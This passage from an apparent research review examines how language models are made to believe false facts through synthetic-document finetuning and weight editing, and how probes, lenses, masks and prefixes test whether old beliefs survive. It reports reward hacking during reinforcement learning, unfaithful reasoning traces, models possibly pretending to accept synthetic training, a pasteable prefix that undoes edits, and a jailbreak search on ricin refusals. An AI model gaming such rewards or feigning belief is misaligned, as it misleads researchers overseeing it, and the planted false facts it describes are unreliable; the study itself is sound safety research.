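Differences in plausibility explain part of the disagreement. When Gao and colleagues trained on answers alone, reasoning halved the multi-step score for arbitrary facts and left it intact for realistic ones. However, the model also learned more arbitrary facts at once (341, compared with 38 realistic ones) and had fewer training questions for each (about 30, compared with 55). A third collection, ReCoE, also consists of counterfactual edits, but reasoning lowered the average score there only from 78.9% to 73.6%.

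Even a plausible fact may be rejected if the training is weak. AlphaEdit's score on direct questions about the realistic updates fell from 96.5% to 17.5% when the model reasoned, a larger drop than on the arbitrary facts. By contrast, SDF made even egregious facts withstand longer reasoning.

The training methods differ in scale. Slocum and colleagues trained each model on 40,000 documents about a single fact. Gao and colleagues used about 60 question-and-response pairs for each arbitrary fact and trained on them ten times. Slocum's documents also discuss the new fact at length, so they give a model more material for defending it than short answers do. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers some evidence that scale matters. Models trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact, and given the fact in the prompt, resisted pressure less well than models trained on 10,000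 documents without such a prompt. Because the two groups also differed in whether the prompt contained the fact, the amount of training may not explain the whole difference.

Other editing experiments also suggest that reversals depend on the training. In *EngramEdit* (2026), a model could use arbitrary MQuAKE edits during step-by-step reasoning when the editor stored them in a separate memory that the intermediate steps could activate. In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed editing with reinforcement learning that rewarded complete responses for reaching the new answer through coherent reasoning. For Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit, this raised the success rate on ZsRE from 18.7% to 50.4%. The same reinforcement learning raised an unedited model only from 2.8% to 5.2%, which they take as evidence that the edit had stored knowledge the model was not expressing. This control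 is weaker than it looks, because the unedited model almost never produced the new answer, so there was little for the training to reward.

The task matters less, because reasoning lowered scores on Gao and colleagues' direct questions as well as on their multi-step ones, which offer more chances to fail than open questions about a single fact. Slocum and colleagues' prompts asked the model to doubt, whereas Gao and colleagues' prompts did not.

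Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller loss, with its multi-step score on arbitrary facts falling only from 84.8% to 78.3%. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because Llama writes shorter traces, which leave less room for old beliefs to appear. But they found no clear relation between trace length and accuracy across most of their training methods, and Slocum and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against length itself being the cause.

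The best explanation is therefore that a model may reject implausible facts while reasoning, and that its training determines how many it rejects. The strongest evidence is the increase from 43.6% to 83.0% with the same model, facts and questions. A direct test would be to teach Qwen3-32B the MQuAKE-CF facts through SDF and ask Gao and colleagues' questions again.

### How far to trust a trace

A model's written reasoning, or trace, can show that the model recalled a fact, but this doesn't establish what produced its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Researchers can test this by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes too. If it rarely does, the trace is weak evidence of how the model produced the answer.

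Traces often fail such tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models used a hint from the prompt to choose an answer but never mentioned the hint in their reasoning. It also cites findings that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to solve the problem. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared models' partial reasoning with a classifier's prediction from their activations and with the answer they gave when forced to stop early. On easier questions, both often revealed the final answer long before the written reasoning did, while on harder questions the answer emerged more gradually.

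Naming Japan's official language is easy, so Qwen may have selected Japanese before it wrote that the answer should be Swedish. Its remark about fiction could then have justified the answer without causing it. Written reasoning did affect the outcome in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the same trained model gave old answers much more often when it reasoned in writing than when it did not. But this comparison does not show which part of the reasoning was responsible. To find out, a researcher could stop the *Naruto* trace just after the model wrote "Swedish" and force an answer, then separately let the trace continue with the sentence about reality removed. If the model still answered Japanese both times, its stated reason for rejecting the new fact would probably not be the real one.

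## What a model's internal activations show

A model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its answer. The model's activations did produce the answer, so researchers examine them for signs that the model treats a new fact as true. They also test whether an old belief has survived by trying to bring it back, by switching off some of the model's weights or adding to its input.

### How a truth probe works

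A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model treats a statement as true. To train one, a researcher runs the model on statements already known to be true or false and records h, the activations at one layer on the last token of each statement. The probe then computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The model's own weights stay fixed.

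Slocum and colleagues trained their main probe on layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 statements built from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Each statement described something, such as a former Colombian airline, and put it in the right or wrong category, and none concerned the new facts. The probe also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements, so it had learned more than how to recognise categories.

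The researchers then applied the probe to two-option questions about the new facts. The gravity question, for example, lists the square law and the cubic law. They read the activations once with the letter for the square law filled in as the answer, and once with the letter for the cubic law. The new fact passes only if the probe classifies the cubic answer as true and the square answer as false. Random classification would meet both conditions a quarter of the time.

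### Most new facts read as true

The probe usually classified facts taught by SDF as true and the old beliefs as false, except for the most egregious facts. This is evidence against the idea that a trained model keeps its old belief internally and merely states the new one.

However, the probe gave similar results for a model that was told the fact only in its system prompt, and that model often abandons the fact when challenged. A model can therefore pass the test without a firm belief. The probe may register what the model treats as true given the current prompt. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training to the prompt, the probe's readings fell more for the prompted model than for the trained one.

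The probe's results also depended on the format of the statements. When the answers were short chat replies instead of single letters, the probe classified the new facts as true less often in the trained model. It also classified many of them as true in the original model, which had never learned them, so the probe probably worked less well on chat replies.

For a useful comparison, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They probed the model's activations on false claims that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that separates true from false, they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

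Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the model identify as the figure 98% of the time. But its internal representation of the figure's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards the true end of the scale, to 0.43, and it defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. After a more intensive form of character training, the representation moved by 0.12 and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. A model can thus learn to talk as if a claim were true while its activations hardly change. The ordinary probe did not show this pattern for most facts taught by SDF.

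Sturgeon and colleagues also found little internal change when they only prompted the model to play the figure, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompted model passed the probe on most facts. The content of the prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues used their prompt to argue for one specific claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues used theirs to describe the figure's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.

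Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe may track something related to belief, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. This is a particular problem for SDF, because training on 40,000 documents about a cubic law greatly raises the probability the model assigns to statements of that law. An ordinary probe cannot fully distinguish whether the model treats a statement as true or just assigns it a high probability.

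### A stricter probe

Slocum and colleagues therefore asked whether any linear probe could tell the new facts from genuine knowledge. They used SDF to teach a single Llama 3.1 8B model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every subject.

The ordinary probe was trained only on general knowledge. The strict probe was also trained on the other implanted falsehoods, labelled as false, and could use any linear difference that set them apart. The implanted true facts prevented it from succeeding just by recognising which facts came from synthetic documents. Testing on a subject left out of training was essential because a layer of this model produces thousands of numbers per token, and some combination of them can easily fit 59 subjects by accident.

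The strict probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it could not distinguish any of the after-cutoff facts, or three of the five before-cutoff ones, from true statements. When the researchers removed the implanted true facts from the probe's training, it identified more of the before-cutoff facts but still missed some of them, along with all the after-cutoff facts. Synthetic training therefore leaves a trace that does not depend on whether the fact is true.

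Both probes can be right. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with true statements near (1, 0), false ones near (0, 0), and the implanted facts near (1, 1). A probe trained on general knowledge would use the first coordinate and classify the implanted facts as true. A probe trained to detect implanted facts would use the second and succeed every time. The model could still rely on the first coordinate when it answers questions.

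### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

A model's activations may mark a fact as recently learned, unusual or often repeated without marking it as false, just as people can often remember that they learned something from a newspaper and still believe it. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which activations showed how recently a model had been trained on something.

To find out what the strict probe was using, they broke a similar probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the 20 features that mattered most were what one would expect of a truth probe. For example, one feature that responds to false claims about geography and history and another that responds to conspiracy theories both counted against a statement being true.

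Two other features that counted in a statement's favour had less to do with truth. They respond to things being statistically normal, or to cautious and traditional choices. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this comes from the wording of the training documents, which use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. A document may present the new fact as a startling discovery that turned out to be correct. This wording is common enough that a trained model often names the new fact when asked whether it has any surprising beliefs.

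The word counts compare synthetic documents with web text. Surprise could explain how the probe separates implanted falsehoods from implanted truths only if the documents about false facts also expressed more surprise than those about true facts. That is plausible, since a writer describing a cubic law of gravity has more to explain away, but testing it would require comparing word counts between those two sets of documents.

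Another feature that counted against a statement responds to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if someone hit a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light. The model might represent implanted facts as hypotheticals, much as Gao and colleagues' model raised the possibility that Japan's official language was Swedish only in a fictional scenario. The feature might also be responding to the subject matter, because a cubic law of gravity resembles the physics in such questions whether or not the model accepts it.

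Training on a new fact can also leave traces of it in a model's activations on unrelated text. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on 2,000 passages of unrelated web text before and after SDF, and the average difference in activations still contained information about the new fact. When they added more of that difference to the trained model's activations, the model began to write text resembling its training documents. Mixing in web text during training reduces this effect, but the researchers left it out to save computing time when they trained the model for the strict probe. That model may have carried stronger traces than the models in their behavioural tests.

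To count as evidence of disbelief, the difference in activations would have to affect the model's output. A researcher could test this by removing the direction found by the strict probe from the activations while the model generates a critique of a text about the cubic law. If the critique no longer called the law false, the direction would have contributed to the denial. If the critique still called it false, the probe would have found a trace that the denial didn't depend on.

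A trace of synthetic training may start out harmless, without being a judgement about truth, and still lead a model to disbelieve a fact later. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF could notice that a fact carries signs of synthetic training and infer that it may be false.

### Neighbouring beliefs

A probe can also measure whether a model treats the consequences of a new fact as true. Some evidence comes from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on documents about one of three egregious facts: false baking instructions, arithmetic that varies from place to place, and a dwarf planet discovered in 2024. For each fact, the probe scored 20 claims that the fact should make more likely, 20 negations of such claims and 20 unrelated claims. For the dwarf planet, one claim in the first group was that schools had updated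 their science curricula in 2025.

Neighbouring beliefs changed in some cases but not others. The arithmetic fact had the clearest effect. The probability of related claims rose on average by 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one, while the probability of their negations fell by 0.22 and 0.26. The baking instructions raised the probability of related claims by 0.27 in the smaller model but barely changed it in the larger one, even though the larger model's probability for the instructions themselves rose by 0.38. The smaller model spread its new beliefs more widely, but its probabilities for unrelated claims also changed when they should not have.

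A model that accepts a new fact but few of its consequences keeps many old beliefs that conflict with the fact. A question that brings up those beliefs could lead the model to deny the fact. The probe results are compatible with this explanation, but the probes did not measure whether the models contradicted themselves.

Training on the false facts also made it harder for a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones in general. Before training, the probe's scores for obviously true and obviously false statements differed by 0.88 on average in the 8B model. Afterwards the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78, even with a newly trained probe. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap intact, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. The drop may therefore be due to a change of subject and style rather than to the falsehoods.

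The related claims that started with low probabilities rose the most, and the negations that started with high probabilities fell the most. This is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a low prior makes a fact harder to instil, because a claim's probability can rise a lot and still end up low. In the 8B model, the baking instructions rose from 0.09 to 0.47, the arithmetic fact from 0.40 to 0.94, and the dwarf planet from 0.85 to 0.94. The planet moved least because it had little room to rise, while the baking instructions had the lowest prior and finished lowest. Three facts are too few to establish a rule, and the number of training documents also varied, from 40,000 for baking to 80,000 for arithmetic.

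### Reading words from the middle layers

A probe needs labelled examples of truth and falsehood. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* instead looks for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the middle of the model's computation. The researchers, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt, so they would not have to train a new model for each fact.

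They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then put unfamiliar false facts in the tag and asked about them. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. These figures may include some responses that cite the prompt, because a separate result that excludes such responses gives about 0.54 for 100 facts.

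Belief rates cannot show whether the model takes the fact to be true or has learned to go along with the tag. To investigate, the researchers used a Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it translates activations partway through a model into words. The logit lens treats those activations as if they were already in the form used by the last layer, whereas the Jacobian lens first multiplies them by a matrix J for that layer. J approximates how a small change in the layer's activations would change the final ones:

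change in final activations ≈ J × change in the layer's activations

The model's output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words were among 15 English and 35 Chinese terms for falsehood, error or confusion, since Qwen's middle layers produce both languages. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

The table gives the readings at the end of the tag, where the model has just finished reading the fact.

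| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF, trained on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF, trained on one fact | False facts taught to other models | 0.324 |
| Trained with the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |

The SDF results are the most relevant to self-contradiction. These models still produced falsity words for other false facts, so training had not disabled the reaction. For the fact they had learned, the reaction was as weak as the original model's reaction to a true statement. But the readings are averages over facts, so they could hide a stronger reaction to a few egregious ones.

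The model trained with the tag is harder to interpret. Another test used simple false statements in the system prompt. Without a tag, the original model's reading was 1.74, while the trained models' readings were between 0.31 and 0.34. When the statement was inside the tag, the trained models' readings fell to 0.01 or less. Training had therefore weakened the reaction to false statements in the system prompt generally, and the tag removed nearly all that was left. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the old lens had stopped working.

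A low reading also did not guarantee that the model would stand by the fact. The tag-trained model's activations had shown almost no sign of rejecting the false fact, yet the model held on to it in only 47% of conversations in which a user twice told it that it was wrong. The original model did so in 0.6%. The readings did not predict which facts the tag-trained model would keep, either. A model can evidently show no sign of rejecting a claim when it reads it and still reject the claim later, once a user gives it a reason to.

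### Training against the measure

The researchers then added reinforcement learning. They rewarded responses that acted on the tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source in either the answer or the reasoning. The belief rate measures almost exactly the same thing, and they warn that this makes it harder to trust, because the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before.

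This can happen easily, as their failed attempts show. In one run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by reducing its reasoning to almost nothing. With an earlier version of the reward, 17% of the rewarded responses did not reflect genuine acceptance of the fact.

The lens is a partly independent check because the reward did not depend on it. After reinforcement learning, the model still showed almost no difference between false and true facts in the tag. When a user pushed back, it held false facts in 55% of conversations, slightly more than before. It now held facts less often when their falsity readings were higher. This supports the idea that the lens measures something relevant to denial, but the correlation was moderate, at −0.37.

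The same problem appears in the larger Qwen3.6-27B without reinforcement learning. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the model acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of responses, so most of its apparent belief was just following the tag.

### Bringing back old answers after a direct edit

If a small change containing no information about a particular fact can bring back the old answer, the edit cannot have erased it. Holmov and colleagues tested this with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that switches off some of the edited weights when multiplied with them. They trained one mask on many edits to make the old answers more probable than the new ones, while removing few weights and otherwise keeping the model's behaviour close to the original. They then applied the mask to edits that were not used to train it.

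The study used two editors: ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which can insert many facts at once across several neighbouring layers. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases.

| Editor and model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Old answer preferred, unseen edits | Original top answer restored, unseen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
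| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask also worked on kinds of fact it was not trained on, restoring the old answer after ROME edits in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the positions it removed was about a tenth of the average across the edited weights, so the mask was not just deleting the editor's largest changes.

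Holmov and colleagues conclude that direct edits suppress old facts without erasing them. By their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal for the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made that layer's contribution to the answer 35 times as large as normal. Attention heads in later layers pick up this signal and pass it on so strongly that it outweighs the old answer. The other main components of those layers, which many researchers think store facts, still process the old fact much as before. When the mask removes the excess attention, the old answer returns.

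They call this mechanism necessary for an edit to succeed, because ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when they kept the mask in place during editing. Since 38% of edits still succeeded, "usually important" seems more accurate. The old fact's survival is less surprising than it sounds, since ROME changes only a single layer. But the experiment shows that the unchanged weights can still produce the old answer once the new signal is weaker.

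In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 artificial input vectors to make an edited model return to its earlier answers, without changing the model's weights. For example, a model edited to call a quarterback a midfielder answered "quarterback" again when the prefix came before the question. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so it could not have contained the test answers.

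The prefix was deliberately engineered to make the model contradict itself. Across three models and five editors, it restored the original model's top answer for 80% of the unseen facts, compared with about 73% for the mask. The editors included AlphaEdit, which Holmov and colleagues had not tested. A version of the prefix made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could paste into a chat window, restored 49%.

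Some of these recoveries may not be memories of the old fact. Between 3% and 15% of the edits, depending on the editor and the model, had never worked. A model might also guess from a French actress's name that she speaks French, even if it no longer remembered anything about her. The same kind of prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models by 54% relative to ordinary questions, so it may encourage accurate recall in general rather than specifically undo edits. A test on invented people with suggestive names would show how much guessing contributes. Guessing is unlikely to account for most of the results, because many of the edited facts are hard to guess from a name.

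### Overwritten, outvoted or hidden

An old belief is overwritten if the model can no longer produce it unless the prompt supplies it. It is outvoted if the computation behind it still runs but a stronger signal favours the new fact. It is hidden if the model still represents the old belief as true but gives a different answer.

After a direct edit, the model can usually still produce the old answer, but the new one is stronger. A mask or a prefix trained on other facts can restore the old answer by shifting the balance between the two. This also fits surface compliance, where an edited model produces the new answer but picks the old one when given both. A fifth to a third of edits resisted the mask or the prefix. In those cases, the old answer may be gone, or these tools may be too crude to find it.

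Whether a model's activations still show the old belief after SDF depends on the fact. For plausible facts, the evidence is against a hidden old belief. The ordinary probe classifies the old belief as false, and even the strict probe cannot distinguish the after-cutoff facts from genuine knowledge. But the probes do not show whether training overwrote the old belief or left it in place and outweighed it. Deleting the LoRA correction would restore the old belief exactly, but that would not show what the original weights contribute while the correction is active.

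A recovery prefix could help settle this. Wang and colleagues' automated search for prompts that broke a model's refusals never brought back its old knowledge about ricin, which may mean that SDF makes old beliefs harder to recover than direct editing does. But their search rewarded compliance with a harmful request, while Baser and colleagues rewarded the old answer. A fair comparison would be to teach one model several hundred false facts through SDF, train a prefix to restore some of the old answers, and test whether it also restores the rest.

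"Outvoted" best describes egregious facts taught by SDF, though whether the new fact or the old belief prevails can depend on the context. The ordinary probe often fails to read these facts as true, and the models state the old belief when asked to criticise the new one. But a model also uses the cubic law in physics problems, which counts against the idea that it holds a hidden belief in the square law all the time. Running the same probe on the gravity model during a physics problem and again during a request for criticism would test this directly. If the probe favoured the cubic law during the problem and the square law during the criticism, what the model treats as true would depend on the prompt. If it favoured the square law both times, the model would be calculating with a law it represented as false.

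## Experiments that vary the training data

Measuring a trained model's activations can show that an old belief survived, but not which feature of the training allowed it to survive. To look for causes, Slocum and colleagues changed one feature of the training data at a time and measured how much the model then agreed with the new fact.

### How many documents a new fact needs

Models were trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents. They typically began to agree with the new fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they already agreed strongly with subtle and before-cutoff facts on open and two-option questions. Training on more than 10,000 documents still helped for egregious facts and in the side-by-side comparison of a true and a false world.

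The log-odds formula predicts this result if more documents produce a larger shift. An egregious fact starts from a lower prior, and a comparison seems to receive a smaller share of the shift, so both need more training. A model might therefore contradict itself because its training was long enough for one kind of question but too short for another. But the results stop at 40,000 documents, where agreement with egregious facts in the comparison was still low, so they don't show whether ten times as many would be enough.

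The number of different documents matters too. Slocum and colleagues kept the length of training fixed and replaced new documents with repeats of old ones. Training then worked almost as well for plausible facts but worse for egregious ones. One egregious claim was that human reviewers skip code below a certain comment. On open questions, the model agreed with this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 documents once, but 50% of the time after training on 2,000 documents about twenty times each.

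Plausible facts may suffer a similar loss that is hard to see in percentages. If we treat agreement as a probability, a fall from 80% to 50% is a loss of 1.4 in log-odds. The same loss would lower agreement from 99% to 96%, which a test with a modest number of questions could easily miss.

### Variety and the use of a new fact

Another experiment kept every corpus at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to write them. In the least varied corpus, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description of the false world. These paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the model was asked about the fact directly, but much less well when it was tested on whether it used the fact in related tasks.

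In the formula, variety seems to increase the share of the shift that reaches other contexts. A developer who asked only direct questions would see little difference between models trained on the two corpora, even though the one trained on paraphrases would still use the old belief in many related tasks.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether more repetition could replace variety. When they trained the model on repeated statements of an invented fact for 192 steps instead of 24, it became no better at applying the fact or combining it with other knowledge. They then used the same 192 steps to train it on 24 different prompts that only required recalling or restating the fact. The gap between reciting the fact and answering correctly from it shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Varying the wording was enough to make the fact more usable, since the examples contained no worked applications.

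The format of the text has a smaller effect. Slocum and colleagues found that plain explanatory text worked less well than documents totaling the same number of tokens. Synthetic conversations worked as well as documents if the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Training on the replies alone, the usual practice, lowered agreement.

### Consistency, realism and credible sources

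To find out what makes a document effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the description of the false world, supported the new fact only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with a different goal each time. Removing the contradictions and stating the fact more directly each raised agreement substantially. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

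The researchers also varied how credible the sources in their finished corpus seemed. They replaced invented people and institutions with famous ones, replaced them with other believable inventions, or removed them altogether. None of these changes made a difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered agreement on some tests, especially the side-by-side comparison, where the descriptions are highly technical. That rewrite also made the documents more generic, so a loss of authority may not explain the drop.

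The credibility of a document's source made little difference in training, whereas a careful reader would trust a famous institution more than an unknown one and would hardly trust a document with a blank where the author's name should be. The original Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on many subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. It is therefore unlikely that models deny egregious facts because they dismissed the documents as poor evidence during training.

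After training, models rated the documents about their own new fact as more realistic than the original Llama did. For some facts from before the cutoff, including the Kansas referendum, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web text.

### Documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the false account and identified which parts were wrong. Another version called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

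The labels weakened agreement with egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. The models could understand the labels, because when asked whether to trust the documents, they easily recognised them as false. They either did not use this ability during training or learned the content anyway.

A simple explanation is that training rewards the model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. The model still has to predict a sentence about the cubic law when it follows a notice that the document is false. The notice would protect the old belief only if the model learned to produce the cubic law after such notices and nowhere else.

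The labels may have affected plausible facts too, but the effect would be hard to see in probabilities close to 100%. Suppose training raises a fact's log-odds by 9 without a label and by 6 with one. For a plausible fact with prior log-odds of −2, the label would lower the final log-odds from +7 to +4, and the probability only from 99.9% to 98%. For an egregious fact with prior log-odds of −6, the label would lower the final log-odds from +3 to 0, and the probability from 95% to 50%.

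The experiment also does not show that an article debunking a claim would teach a model the claim. These documents began with a warning and then treated the new fact as true for hundreds of words, whereas a debunking article argues against the claim throughout.

### Training a model to pretend

An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which the chatbot stated the new fact. The system prompt described the false world, labelled the description false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. Despite being trained repeatedly to state the fact, the models did not believe it when tested without this prompt, whatever the fact's class.

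| Added to the training text | Format | Egregious facts | More plausible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the text is false | Documents | Agreement lower | Little or no change |
| Notice, summary and list of false parts | Documents | Agreement lower | Little or no change |
| Notice that the text is false | Conversations | Agreement lower | No change |
| Summary and instruction to pretend | Documents | Agreement prevented | Agreement weakened, especially in the side-by-side comparison |
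| False description and instruction to pretend | Conversations | Agreement prevented | Agreement prevented |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed the part of the model's computation that handles role-play but didn't change its ordinary truthful answers. In terms of the task-inference formula, training would raise the probability of the cubic law when the task is to pretend, but not when the task is to answer sincerely.

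Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on a role, is that the system prompt already contained the false description, so the model could predict the chatbot's replies from the prompt and had less to store in its weights. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for that token is p − 1. If the prompt raises p from 5% to 95%, the slope goes from −0.95 to −0.05, which makes the direct push on that score nineteen times weaker.

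The document experiments favour the role as the explanation. Both the longest notice and the instruction to pretend came with a summary of the false account, so both helped the model predict the text. Yet the notice only weakened the model's belief in egregious facts, while the instruction prevented the model from accepting them at all. The conversation format alone cannot explain the result either, because notices in conversations did not change the model's belief in plausible facts.

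Training can tie a fact to a prompt even without an instruction to pretend. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, a tag stating the fact came before each training document. A low learning rate raised the model's agreement with the fact only when the tag was present, while higher learning rates also raised it without the tag. Supplying the fact in the prompt during training may therefore contribute to this dependence on the prompt, particularly when the learning rate is low.

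A direct test would use the same conversations and the same description of the false world, but present the description as true and leave out the instruction to pretend. If the model still disbelieved the fact without the prompt, the description alone would be enough to cause the disbelief. If it believed the fact, that would suggest the disbelief came from asking the model to play a role.

Role-play is a poor explanation for contradictions after ordinary SDF, because the documents contain no instruction to pretend. It could matter for later models if they recognised synthetic documents during training and pretended to believe them. Slocum and colleagues consider this a greater threat to SDF than a model only recognising that the documents are fake.

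### Facts a model knows but does not use

Some apparent denials and confessions occur only because training has made a model likely to mention the subject of the new fact. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Models trained without the masked tag and the web text sometimes named the subject of the new fact. They named it about as often when told that they had recently learned something true, so their answers did not depend on whether they treated the fact as true.

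Researchers who plant facts for safety tests often have the opposite problem, where a model answers direct questions about the new fact correctly but doesn't use the fact in a relevant task. For example, a model may have learned that European regulators prefer a cautious style of programming, but not apply this when it rewrites a company's software.

A salience problem can look like denial because the model acts on its old belief. As with a failure of recall, a reminder helps tell the two apart. If a prompt mentions the subject without indicating which answer is right, a model with a salience problem should use the new fact.

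The simplest remedy is to drop the tag, the web text or both, since each reduces salience. A developer can also write documents that resemble the intended task. For example, a document about regulators and rewriting business software is more likely to influence how the model rewrites such software than a document about regulators in general.

A cruder method is to place the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents. This can improve recall more than the other remedies, but it makes some models write like web pages and makes them much worse chat assistants. Training on each document about three times can also make a model more likely to act on a new fact, even when the total amount of training stays the same. This can be consistent with the loss from training on each document twenty times, since a few repetitions may strengthen a fact before the lack of variety becomes a problem.

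SDF can also damage how a model formats its replies. Synthetic documents lack chat formatting, and a model trained on them may lose the ability to end its turn. It answers normally, then continues with random tokens or something like a web page. This can affect 2–10% of replies in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but almost never happens in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following can fall too, so a wrong answer after SDF may be a sign of general damage to the model.

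Every way of changing salience therefore has a drawback. Slocum and colleagues found that cutting the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000 strongly reduced unwanted mentions of the new fact but also weakened belief in it. Training the model to predict the tag, instead of leaving it out of the loss, lowered agreement on questions about consequences and in the side-by-side comparison.

### How long a new fact lasts

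A new fact may also fade as the model learns other things. An early study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), suggested that a fact lasts longer if it contradicts what the model already knows. The researchers inserted five outlandish facts into Google's PaLM-8B, one at a time, while the model was training on ordinary instructions. They wrote 200 versions of each fact, all with the same few surprising keywords. In one version, mammals appeared 79 million years ago.

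The model could still predict many of the keywords 10,000 training steps after it last saw the fact. Even ten presentations had a lasting effect. The model forgot mundane paragraphs with the same keywords much sooner, and it also soon forgot the outlandish paragraphs when their words were in random order. Surprise alone therefore does not explain why the model remembered the outlandish facts for so long.

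This need not contradict the finding that implausible facts are the hardest to instil, because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues gave the model the text leading up to a keyword and checked whether it predicted the keyword, but did not ask it whether the paragraph was true. A model could complete a sentence about the cubic law after months of further training and still call the law false.

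The inserted facts also affected unrelated answers. After learning the figure of 79 million years, the model used "79" for the running speed of mammals and the distance they travelled. The number had become likely even where the fact did not apply, which is another reason not to treat recall as belief.

The memories of outlandish facts survived ordinary training, but they almost disappeared when Sun and colleagues changed the training to repeatedly discard the smallest 85% of the accumulated weight changes. Performance on the main task hardly changed. The models they used are now old, but the distinction between remembering a fact durably and accepting it as true still matters.

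O'Neill and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a model has to learn one new fact after another. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, merging each LoRA correction into the weights before training the next. They then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught every fact by repeating statements, and 46% when they had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

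The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the method for each stage separately, to test whether the difference came from how the model first learned a fact or from what it learned afterwards. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| Method for the ten later facts | Original fact taught by repetition | Original fact taught by varied examples |
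|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Nearly all of the difference came from the later training. Teaching the original fact carefully did not clearly protect it when the ten facts that followed were taught badly. One possible reason is that 24 steps on a repeated statement changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so the benefit of varied examples may come partly from smaller weight changes.

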